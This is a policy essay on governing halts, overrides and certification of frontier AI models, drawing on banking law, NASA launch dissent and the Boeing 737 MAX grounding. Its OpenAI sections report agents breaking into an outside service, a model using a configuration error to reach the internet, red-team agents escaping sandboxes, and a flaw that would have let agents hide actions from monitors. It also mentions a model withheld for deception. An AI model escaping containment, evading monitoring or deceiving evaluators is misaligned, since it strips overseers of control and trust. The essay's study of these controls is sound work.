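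The evidence on whether the 1991 law reduced losses is discouraging. Congressional auditors reported in 2011 that it had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund after the 2008 crisis. Every bank that went through the procedure for lack of capital and then failed cost the fund money. Relative to assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had not gone through it. That comparison leaves out banks that raised capital in time because of the procedure, so it may make the law look less useful than it was. It also can't show whether supervisors acted earlier than they would have under the old rules.

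One likely weakness is that the trigger comes too late. A bank often records losses long after making the bad loans or investments, so its capital can look healthy until shortly before it fails. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised when its depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023. A duty to halt an AI model would have the same weakness if the developer tested for a dangerous ability only twice a year.

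If a bank's collapse costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the law normally requires the supervising agency's inspector general to report within six months on why it happened and recommend how to prevent a repeat. The agency must release the report on request. A developer could require a similar review whenever a model causes serious harm while running under an override.

### Three approvals for a bank rescue

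Another section of the U.S. Code requires the FDIC to handle a failed bank using the method that costs the insurance fund least. The FDIC normally can't protect deposits above the insured limit if that would increase the fund's losses. The systemic risk exception allows the Treasury Secretary to set those restrictions aside if they would have "serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability" and if the proposed help would avoid or reduce those effects.

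The Secretary first needs written recommendations from the FDIC's board and the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, each backed by two-thirds of its members. With every seat filled, that means four of five FDIC directors and five of seven governors. The Secretary must also consult the President, document the decision and explain its basis to two congressional committees within three days. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, then reviews the decision and reports to Congress on how it is likely to affect the behavior of banks and uninsured depositors. The FDIC recovers any loss through a special charge on the banking industry.

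In the crisis of 2008 and 2009, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve recommended the exception for five measures. The Treasury made formal determinations for three: a planned sale of Wachovia, support for Citigroup, and a programme that guaranteed new bank debt across the industry. Officials had already announced the other two, but the Treasury made no determination for either. The announcements alone could have calmed markets and encouraged banks to take more risk, yet they didn't trigger the duties to consult the President, document a decision and notify Congress. An AI protocol should therefore impose such duties as soon as anyone announces an override, even if it never takes effect.

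According to the FDIC, the version of the exception in force in 2008 required the same votes but could also cover banks that were still open. The present version applies only to winding up a bank already in receivership. Regulators used it in March 2023, when they closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday and by Sunday evening had invoked the exception for both it and Signature Bank in New York. All depositors got their money back, including those with more than the insured limit of $250,000. The FDIC initially estimated the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at about $16 billion.

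That weekend is good evidence that an override with demanding requirements can still be quick, because two boards and the Treasury reached agreement in about two days. The effect on later behaviour is more worrying, since depositors at other large banks may now expect the same protection and take less care over where they put their money. If a government released every halted flagship model on national security grounds, developers would likewise start to plan on the override. A bill that the U.S. House of Representatives considered would require the Treasury's record to include the factors, analyses and data behind its decision, which would at least make repeated overrides easier to criticise.

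An AI developer could require two-thirds of its safety committee and a named public official to approve any release that overrides a halt. Requiring two approvals is a much weaker check if the same people give both. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve are separate bodies, but OpenAI's two boards share many directors. If both OpenAI boards had to approve an override, the protocol should count only the votes of directors who sit on only one of them.

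### How NASA overruled its safety chief

One official can also openly override an objection, as NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, did in June 2006. He approved the launch of the space shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121 although his chief engineer and safety chief had voted against it. Three years earlier, a piece of foam from the external fuel tank had struck the shuttle Columbia during launch. The damage caused Columbia to break apart on its return, killing its seven astronauts.

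The argument in 2006 was about the ice-frost ramps, the foam covering 37 brackets on Discovery's tank. Engineers had rated the risk from the ramps "probable/catastrophic", which according to SpaceNews meant that they would probably cause the loss of a shuttle at some point in 100 flights. NASA planned at most 18 flights before retiring the fleet. A proposed redesign had done badly in wind tunnel tests, so NASA could either fly with the old ramps or wait for a better design.

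At a two-day review that ended on 17 June, Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, voted "no-go". NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a joint propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres that also considered the risk unacceptable. Wayne Hale, who managed the shuttle programme, favoured flying but thought the risk was too high for him to accept by himself, so he passed the decision up to Griffin.

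SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006) records the reasons Griffin gave at a press conference that day. He doubted the "probable" rating because shuttles had flown 114 times with these ramps and none had been lost to them. Falling foam might ruin the vehicle for re-entry, but it wouldn't stop the crew from reaching the space station, where they could wait about 80 days for a rescue shuttle. Grounding the fleet would also squeeze the remaining station flights into the last years before 2010, when he would be under more pressure to rush. He said it wasn't the job of his chief engineer and safety chief to worry about the schedule four years ahead.

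The flight record was weaker evidence than Griffin suggested. If "probable" means an even chance of losing a shuttle over 100 flights, the risk per flight is about 0.7 percent. NASA would then have had about a 45 percent chance of completing 114 flights without such a loss, so a clean record is weak evidence that the engineers were wrong. On the same assumption, the chance of losing a shuttle in the remaining 18 flights was about 12 percent.

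His distinction between crew and vehicle was much more persuasive, and the two dissenters accepted it. In a joint statement published by NASA (2006), they wrote that the agency should redesign the ramps before flying but that the crew could return safely. The distinction wasn't a complete answer, because the rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps. In *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, Harwood (2006) reports that O'Connor acknowledged this and said NASA would have had to think hard before sending the rescue shuttle.

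O'Connor explained that a dissent would usually lead to a second review at a higher level. Griffin was the highest level of appeal and had attended the first review, so there was no second one. According to *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006), both dissenters put their objections on record by crossing out the printed sentence on the launch certificate that said they concurred. Scolese wrote, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle," and added that he wouldn't appeal because the crew could shelter on the station.

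The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* called it unprecedented for NASA to launch after both offices had found an unacceptable risk. Discovery took off on 4 July and landed safely 13 days later. The safe return doesn't show who was right, because at a risk of 0.7 percent, more than 99 flights in 100 would end safely.

NASA's written procedure has since become more detailed. Its *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, archived in 2008, gave staff three choices: agree, disagree but support the decision, or submit a dissent for the next level of management to review. Under a directive from NASA (2023), the two sides must first write down the facts they agree on. The dissenter can then appeal up to the Administrator, and a manager who overrules a lower-level decision must explain why to the person who raised the issue and to the managers above. If a decision puts people's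 lives at risk, those people or their spokesperson must formally agree to take the risk.

That last rule is hard to apply to AI. Discovery's astronauts could weigh the risk and refuse to fly, but the people a dangerous model might harm usually don't know that anyone is deciding for them. A chief executive could reasonably override a halt alone if only the company's money is at stake, but if the model could hurt outsiders, someone outside the company should also have to agree.

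The Challenger disaster of January 1986 is a contrasting case. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against flying because cold weather might stop the rubber seals in the booster joints from working. NASA officials challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and the officials who gave final approval never heard about the objection. All seven people on board died. A presentation by NASA (2021) dates serious doubts about the joint's design to 1977 and the first erosion of a seal in flight to 1981.

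In 2006, by contrast, the person who took the risk had heard the objections, put his name to the decision and answered questions about it in public. But people can still get used to a danger even when dissent is well recorded. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that before Columbia's loss, foam had come off one part of the tank on about 10 percent of the flights with usable evidence. The board struggled to understand how NASA had missed that trend after the lesson of Challenger. Each override of an AI halt should therefore list earlier overrides for the same danger, so that the signer can see whether an exception is becoming routine.

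### Letting any employee stop a model

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting staff pause training, because an engineer who sees a model trying to break out of its test environment may have only minutes to act, while people who object to a launch usually have days to make their case. The longer a pause lasts, the more senior the approval it would need, and the project's board would have the final say on whether to extend it or resume training.

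A simple calculation supports requiring more seniority for longer pauses. Suppose a pause costs $100,000 an hour and would prevent $500 million of damage if the danger is real. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real is greater than the pause's total cost divided by $500 million, a threshold that rises with the length of the pause. The last column shows one way a company might divide the authority.

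| Length of pause | Cost | Chance of danger needed to justify it | Who could approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100,000 | 0.02% | Any member of staff |
| 1 day | $2.4 million | 0.5% | Head of safety |
| 1 week | $16.8 million | 3.4% | Safety committee |
| 30 days | $72 million | 14.4% | Full board |

A one-hour pause is worthwhile even if the chance of danger is only one in 5,000, so a junior engineer shouldn't have to prove her case first. A month's pause needs much better evidence, which the company has had time to collect by then. These figures are invented, and a developer should work out its own for each kind of system.

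The right to start a stop should extend to contractors and to outside evaluators working inside the company, since any of them might be the first to see a problem. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, senior staff would take turns as the person who carries out stops. Whoever held the job would have no contact with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of acting. The President could also order a stop, but only through the same person, because the data centre would be cut off from outside networks. A company would need a deputy on every shift, or one missed call could prevent anyone from stopping the model.

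Mistaken stops need not be very disruptive. If 1,000 people each made one mistaken stop every ten years, a developer would have about 100 a year. At an hour each, they would take up just over 1 percent of the year. A public service is different because stopping it also affects customers, some of which may be hospitals. For such a service, an employee's stop could switch users to an older model instead of cutting them off.

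The short stop should end automatically unless someone with the authority to extend it does so. A second stop should require something new, such as another failed test, even if a different person calls it. Otherwise, ten colleagues with the same worry could take turns and stop a model for ten hours without asking anyone senior. A hurried patch should also count as a reason to look again, since Hastings-Woodhouse warns that quick fixes can teach a model to hide bad behaviour.

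Other industries offer useful precedents for protecting a person who calls an emergency stop, but they don't go far enough. Many construction and manufacturing firms let workers stop unsafe work, and in *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980) the US Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse tasks that they reasonably fear could kill or seriously injure them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that this right lets workers refuse their own duties but not halt a whole project. A developer would therefore have to include protection for people who halt a project in its employment contracts.

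US law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Under that standard, an employee who stopped a model and turned out to be wrong would still be protected from dismissal if her reasons were sensible at the time.

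She may also want someone else to argue her case. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting a representative speak for a dissenter who wants to stay anonymous, and having experts from outside the dissenter's chain of command review the dispute, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to do. The designated person would have to know who asked for a stop, but could keep her name from her managers. However, POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a review by a government watchdog group, found few public examples of dissent channels changing an agency's policy.

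A developer should punish people who lie to stop a model, but not people who make honest mistakes. An employee who invents a test result to delay a rival team deserves to be fired, while one who misreads a real result only needs the mistake explained. Someone who repeatedly calls stops without new evidence could lose that power for a few months but keep the right to report dangers. The head of the delayed team shouldn't decide the penalty, because he has a reason to discourage future stops. An executive who falsifies the grounds for an override should face at least the same punishment, since an improper release can do far more damage than an improper pause.

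### The override record

A chief executive who overrides a halt should leave a record that someone who wasn't present for the decision can check. It can fit on one page. The example below is for a hospital that needs a halted model to repair its systems.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | The chair of the board, who alone approved the exception |
| Reason | Attackers have locked patient records, and the older model failed to find the flaw they used |
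| Evidence | The failed test behind the halt, the hospital's request, and the head of safety's objection in her own words |
| Expiry | 6 pm on 14 March, 48 hours after approval, for 12 named security staff |
| Who is told | The head of safety and the safety committee at once, the outside evaluator within an hour, the regulator within a day |

A named person should sign each override, even when a committee makes the decision. In that case, the record should also list how each member voted. The signer has to identify the rule being set aside and explain why following it would do more harm than overriding it. "Commercial need" isn't a sufficient reason, because it would apply to almost any launch.

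The evidence must include the case against the override. O'Connor and Scolese each needed only a couple of handwritten sentences to explain what they objected to and why they didn't appeal. If the emergency leaves no time to gather documents, the signer could add them within a day, but the name, reason and expiry should be in writing before anyone turns the model on.

The override should expire automatically at the stated time. To extend it, the signer should have to make a new decision based on the facts at that time, as a bank supervisor must after 90 days. No emergency override should let a company publish a model's weights, because publication can't be undone when the override expires.

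The people on the notification list need to hear of an override soon enough to object while it is still running. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a system the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, the system cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs drills that aim to deliver such a message in under ten minutes. A developer could run a similar drill with a fictitious override and time how long the head of safety, the evaluator and the regulator each take to reply.

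## Certifying that deployment may start or resume

An override lets a halted model run for a few hours or days before the halt applies again. For the model to return for good, someone has to certify that it meets the conditions for deployment. Aviation regulators routinely make this kind of decision about aircraft. They certified the Boeing 737 MAX badly at first, and were much more careful when they had to decide whether it could fly again.

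### Twenty months on the ground

In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases a system called MCAS, which automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down, had acted on false readings from a single sensor. On 13 March the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency order barring American airlines from flying the two MAX models in service, and everyone else from flying them in the United States. The order cited satellite data and evidence from the wreckage that pointed to a possible shared cause.

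The order allowed flights without passengers for storage, repairs and tests, if the FAA gave permission. It contained no conditions for the aircraft's return, which was reasonable three days after a crash, when nobody knew what needed repair. The FAA published draft conditions in August 2020 and invited public comments on them. The final version, an airworthiness directive that bound every American owner of the aircraft, required six things:

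- new flight-control software, which compares two sensors and limits how often and how far MCAS can act
- new display software that warns pilots when the sensors disagree
- revised emergency procedures in the flight manual
- rerouted wiring for the part of the tail that MCAS moves
- a test of the sensors
- a flight without passengers after the work.

Airlines also had to retrain their pilots, partly in simulators. A technical board reviewed the design changes. It included experts from NASA and the Air Force, none of whom had worked on the original certification. FAA Administrator Steve Dickson flew the repaired aircraft himself, and on 18 November 2020 he signed the order that ended the grounding.

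His signature alone did not return the aircraft to passenger service. Each airline still needed approval for its training, and each aircraft needed its repairs. FAA inspectors would examine every aircraft that Boeing had built during the grounding and issue its certificate themselves. An AI protocol could also separate its approvals, with one for the model, one for the safeguards around it and one for each place where it runs, since a model that is safe enough for a company's own security team may not be safe enough for the public.

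### What Boeing had certified for itself

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 employees, overseen by an FAA office with a few dozen staff. Boeing paid the unit's employees, but they acted for the FAA when they checked whether a design met the rules.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated this arrangement, and its final report of September 2020 harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew of the test, but the FAA never heard about it. In 2017, Boeing learned that a warning of sensor disagreement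 didn't work on most of its MAX aircraft. It planned to wait until 2020 to fix the fault, and an employee acting for the FAA agreed to the delay. Boeing didn't tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee published, 39 percent of these employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA also made mistakes. It approved Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had made the system much more powerful. A regulator that signed every approval itself could have made the same mistake if the manufacturer still controlled the information it received.

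Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each person who does the delegated work and give them direct access to an FAA adviser. A manufacturer faces penalties if its managers interfere with these people. The manufacturer must also disclose safety-critical information about systems that, like MCAS, can act without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate a finding that a design meets the rules until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. The FAA did not let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some new MAX aircraft until September 2025, when Boeing and FAA inspectors began issuing them in alternate weeks.

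### How OpenAI restarted its training

AI developers have so far decided for themselves when to end their voluntary halts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists what the company stopped after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research systems if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then examined each kind of work before letting it resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

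Some of the conditions for restarting were concrete enough for an engineer to test. Work that executed model-written code needed stronger isolation, and a single compromised service must not be enough to open a path to the internet. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. For that run, OpenAI wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but did not say how much. It wrote that on 18 August and restarted the run on 28 August. Outsiders can't tell how much evidence it gathered in between.

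In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models. In a statement quoted by The Siasat Daily, the company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Because this condition depends on the company's own confidence, only OpenAI could know when it had been met.

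OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, broke out of their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our ...".

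That is a lower standard than "no route to the internet". It allows a route that is hard to use, or one that the monitors would notice. It may still be the right standard, because nobody can prove that a complicated network has no gaps. But OpenAI disclosed it on 23 October, three weeks after acting on it, so nobody outside the company could object beforehand. The FAA, by contrast, published its conditions for the MAX three months before it lifted the ban.

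Press accounts name no outside body that approved the restart. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. A certifier who relied on that assurance would have depended on the company's word much as the FAA depended on Boeing's.

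OpenAI used a test that was easier to check when it restored internal use of a model that had misbehaved on long tasks. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had gone wrong, with a new monitoring system in place. It reports that the system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that those it missed were of low severity. An evaluator with the same records could repeat the test, but the test can't show how the monitor would handle a kind of misbehaviour that hasn't happened yet.

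OpenAI declined to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Astra wasn't one of the paused models, and OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further for later versions of GPT-6. Whoever certifies those versions should know about the deception that kept Astra from being released and repeat the tests it failed, even if the new model has a different name.

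### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic also suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei announced the pause along with the delay to pretraining and the 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successor.

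These delays end in different ways. Pretraining has moved from November to January, a fixed delay that Anthropic is using to shift technical staff to safety and security and to set up computing systems that better protect its models' weights from theft. Anyone can check the date, but reaching January won't show that the new systems work. The release pause is meant to let safety measures keep up with development, but that purpose doesn't provide a test for when to end it.

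A precise condition is harder to write here than it was for the MAX. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, so there is no particular fault to repair. Anthropic could still have said what work it wanted finished and who would confirm it. The company had listed its shares eleven days earlier, and Amodei called the delays costly. Only the chief executive can declare the pause over, and investors will press for an early end.

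| Halt | What stopped | Condition for return | Who judged it | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, March 2019 | Passenger flights | Six requirements for each aircraft, plus pilot training | FAA, with outside reviewers | Draft conditions, then a final directive |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training and research use | New security controls; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | OpenAI | The new controls, but no measure of alignment |
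| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI | Tests and repairs, three weeks after the restart |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of new advanced models | Safety measures that keep pace with development | Anthropic | An essay by Amodei |

### A checklist or an argument

A certifier can sign one of two kinds of document. The first is a checklist in which every item must pass, like the FAA's directive. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes one for AI systems in places such as hospitals and ports. It scores a deployment from 0 to 100 on each of risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. A regulator sets thresholds for each country and use, and the deployment is certified only if every score reaches its threshold. (This works only if a high risk score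 means low risk.) Where lives are at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the threshold.

Suppose a model helps a hospital decide which patients to see first, and the threshold for certification is 70 on every scale. The model scores 92, 88, 90 and 95 on the first four scales but only 64 for auditability, because its logs are incomplete. A committee looking at the average, about 86, would probably approve it, but under the checklist it can't be certified. If a patient died, nobody could reconstruct what the model had recommended, however well it scored on the other scales.

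A checklist does worse with dangers that arise when the failures it tests for separately are linked. Suppose a developer must show that its agents rarely escape from their test environment and that its monitor catches those that do. Tests find one escape in 100 attempts, and the monitor misses one escape in 20. Both results pass. If the two failures are unrelated, an agent escapes unnoticed once in 2,000 attempts. But if the trick that gets an agent out also stops the monitor from recording its actions, almost every escape goes unnoticed, and the rate is close to one in 100, about twenty times higher, even though the developer has passed every item.

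The second kind of document, a safety case, exposes this better because it has to be what *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls a structured, defensible argument. The developer in the example would start by claiming that no agent will do serious damage outside its test environment. It would then have to argue, with evidence, that the monitor still works on an agent that has escaped. If the developer supplied only separate tests of each safeguard, a reviewer could send the argument back.

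A safety case can also be well organised and wrong. Its writers usually want approval, and the whole argument can depend on one untested assumption, such as the four-second reaction time at Boeing. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". Too many people had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave also blamed the independent adviser, QinetiQ, for supporting the work without examining it properly.

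A checklist would have caught the Nimrod's open hazards immediately, because someone without expertise can check an item such as "no hazard remains unclassified". The certifier of an AI model should therefore sign both a short checklist and a safety case. The checklist would cover requirements that nobody may waive by argument, such as complete logs and a working way to switch the model off. The safety case would explain how the safeguards work together and name the assumptions it depends on. Someone other than the author should have tried to disprove each of the most important assumptions.

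### Safety cases before a training run continues

On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed something close to this combination. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability may bring unpredicted behaviour, and it doubts it can yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

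OpenAI's technical guidelines cover three defences: training the model to behave, containing it and monitoring it. Several of the guidelines could go on a checklist. A developer would track how often a model recognises that someone is testing it, and stop the training run if the rate passed a set threshold. Automated graders wouldn't see the model's written reasoning, so that training didn't teach it to hide its intentions there. Records of what agents had done would go into storage that nobody can edit, which would help investigators and make it harder for agents to hide their actions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes OpenAI's caveat that the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and not to internal or external deployment.

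Under the principles reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people would review each safety case, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any reviewer could veto the run. The research leaders in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and both would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they had used a misaligned model's output, for instance as training data for another model, and remove its effects.

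On paper, the vetoes improve on the framework that lets OpenAI's chief executive overrule his advisers, but it isn't clear whether he could also overrule a veto. All the reviewers would work for the company, and two of the three kinds of reviewer that IT之家 names are research leaders, who have a professional interest in seeing the run go ahead. Counting incidents in performance reviews would give research leaders a reason to write honest safety cases, but also a reason to describe incidents as minor.

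thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought that full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was. By November OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. A published example, with details removed that would help an attacker, would show how demanding they are. The restart of 1 October, three days after the proposal, would be a good choice, because outsiders already know some of the flaws that the argument had to deal with.

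OpenAI relies on separate reviews for deployment. For instance, it introduced a mandatory alignment test for GPT-6 Astra before wider internal use of the model. In a 30 November essay described by Business Standard, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that developers should have safeguards in place before AI systems cross each of a series of thresholds above human intelligence. Each threshold would then need its own certificate, and somebody would have to decide who signs it.

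### Who may certify under state law

Two California laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, begin to set rules for private evaluators. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with rules on independence, objectivity, record-keeping and reporting results. From January 2029, only registered auditors will be able to carry out the audits the law covers, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026).

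The agency's criteria will largely determine what a verifier has to examine under SB 813. If the criteria require access to models before release and to versions trained not to refuse, a certificate could mean a good deal, but if they accept a review of the company's paperwork, it will mean very little. Developers can release a model without a certificate, because SB 813 doesn't oblige them to hire a verifier. A developer that wants an assessment would presumably choose and pay the verifier. Illinois also has a new law, SB 315, and a company that operates in both states will want one assessment to satisfy both laws.

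Companies need some other reason to seek a voluntary certificate. An early version of SB 813, in 2025, offered a developer a defence in some injury lawsuits if an approved body had certified its model. That would be a strong incentive, but it would also make a carelessly issued certificate more harmful, because the injured person would have to overcome it in court. Insurers and large customers could create a gentler incentive by asking for a certificate before they sign a contract, as Saparning proposes.

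OpenAI backed both bills. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* quotes the company as saying that it had opposed or stayed neutral on some of that year's California bills, but changed its position because of a recent jump in capabilities.

 

### The case for private verifiers, and the objection

The best argument for private verifiers is the shortage of public ones. The FAA delegated work to Boeing partly because it couldn't employ enough specialists, and a government AI office has to compete with developers for the same small group of people. Private organisations can pay more, hire faster and work for several states. Outside checks of this kind can also find flaws that a developer has missed, as METR and Redwood did inside OpenAI's systems.

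Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body would pool that expertise. He modelled it on FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds and the US government oversees. TechCentral reports that the AI laboratories would pay for the new body and that independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

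The objection, which Bullock raised against Anthropic's draft bill, is that verifiers who depend on developers for contracts will compete to be lenient. This can happen without bribery. Boeing's employees felt pressure even though they were formally acting for the government, and a small evaluation firm with three possible customers may feel more.

Joint funding reduces that problem because no single developer can end the verifier's income, but the developers could still act together to keep the budget too small for difficult tests. The 2020 aviation law suggests further protections that would suit a state register of auditors. The state could approve the individuals who do the work as well as their firm, give them an official to call when a client pressures them, and fine a developer that withholds a test result. It could also repeat a random sample of assessments itself, which would give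 verifiers a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on their clients' goodwill.

### Expiry, withdrawal and released weights

A certificate describes a model on the day someone tested it. Saparning's certificate would state the permitted use, any conditions, the version of the rules that applied and an expiry date. It would also carry a digital fingerprint of the evidence, a code that changes if anyone later alters a file. The fingerprint would not reveal omissions, so a file that left out Boeing's simulator test would still have had a valid one.

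An AI model's certificate should lapse when the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools, and otherwise after a few months. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous as outsiders learn to get around its safeguards. Researchers found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards in about two days.

Saparning would let the issuer suspend or revoke a certificate after a serious incident, a change in the model's behaviour or a change in the law. That power may not be enough. In December 2018, after the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It had already sent pilots an emergency instruction, and it left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months later. An official who approved a product has to admit a mistake to withdraw that approval,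 so a protocol should specify findings that oblige the certifier to withdraw a certificate, and should let someone else withdraw it if the certifier doesn't.

Withdrawing a certificate does almost nothing once a developer has published a model's weights, because people who have a copy can keep using it and train out its safeguards. Altman delayed an open model in July 2025 because OpenAI couldn't take it back once it was out, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*.

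A certificate for published weights has to cover everything that others might later do with them. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone finds a way to make a model seriously dangerous, a certifier who reviews a hosted model annually accepts about a 1 percent risk with each review and can withdraw the certificate when the danger appears. For published weights, she accepts a risk of nearly 10 percent over ten years and can't recall them. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyber attacks, and reported that it still fell short of the company's High level. That is the right version to test, though the result holds only for the training methods they had in 2025.

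## Making the rules bind a private developer

Halts, overrides and certificates work only if the developer follows the rules behind them. A company that wrote those rules can rewrite them, and it has most reason to do so when they are about to cost it money. The cost of following such rules has grown quickly for AI developers. When Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, a pause in training was a remote possibility. In the eleven months to August 2026, the company made agreements for computing capacity worth up to $517 billion, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. Many of those agreements run for years, and the company would presumably have to keep paying during a pause.

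### Two promises that gave way

Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. In February 2026 it replaced this pledge with more flexible responses. Semafor quotes a board member who contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", an allusion to Odysseus, whose crew tied him up so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. An executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

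The point about competitors has some force, because a laboratory that stops while others carry on may lose its place at the frontier and leave the public facing nearly the same danger. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and binding rules are meant for cases where a developer expects to change its mind later.

Nathan Calvin of Encode included the dropped pledge in a list of complaints about Anthropic that thezvi reproduces. He also objected to the company's separate "frontier compliance framework", which he said is weaker than the main policy and contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and replied with a list of steps that had cost the company money. For example, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, when it had better safeguards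 against cyberattacks. This shows that a company can be careful without a binding rule, but it doesn't help a regulator or rival who needs to know in advance whether the company will be careful next time.

OpenAI kept its rule but added an exception in its April 2025 framework, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would even consider releasing a model at its Critical level if a rival had already released a similar one. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions.

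A developer has a sensible reason to want such a clause, because withholding a model prevents little harm if anyone can already get the same dangerous ability from a rival's model. But the clause also ties OpenAI's safeguards to those of its least careful competitor. If every large developer had the same clause, one careless release would give all the others grounds to relax their safeguards.

### Promises and the agencies that police them

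The table lists five ways to bind a developer, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

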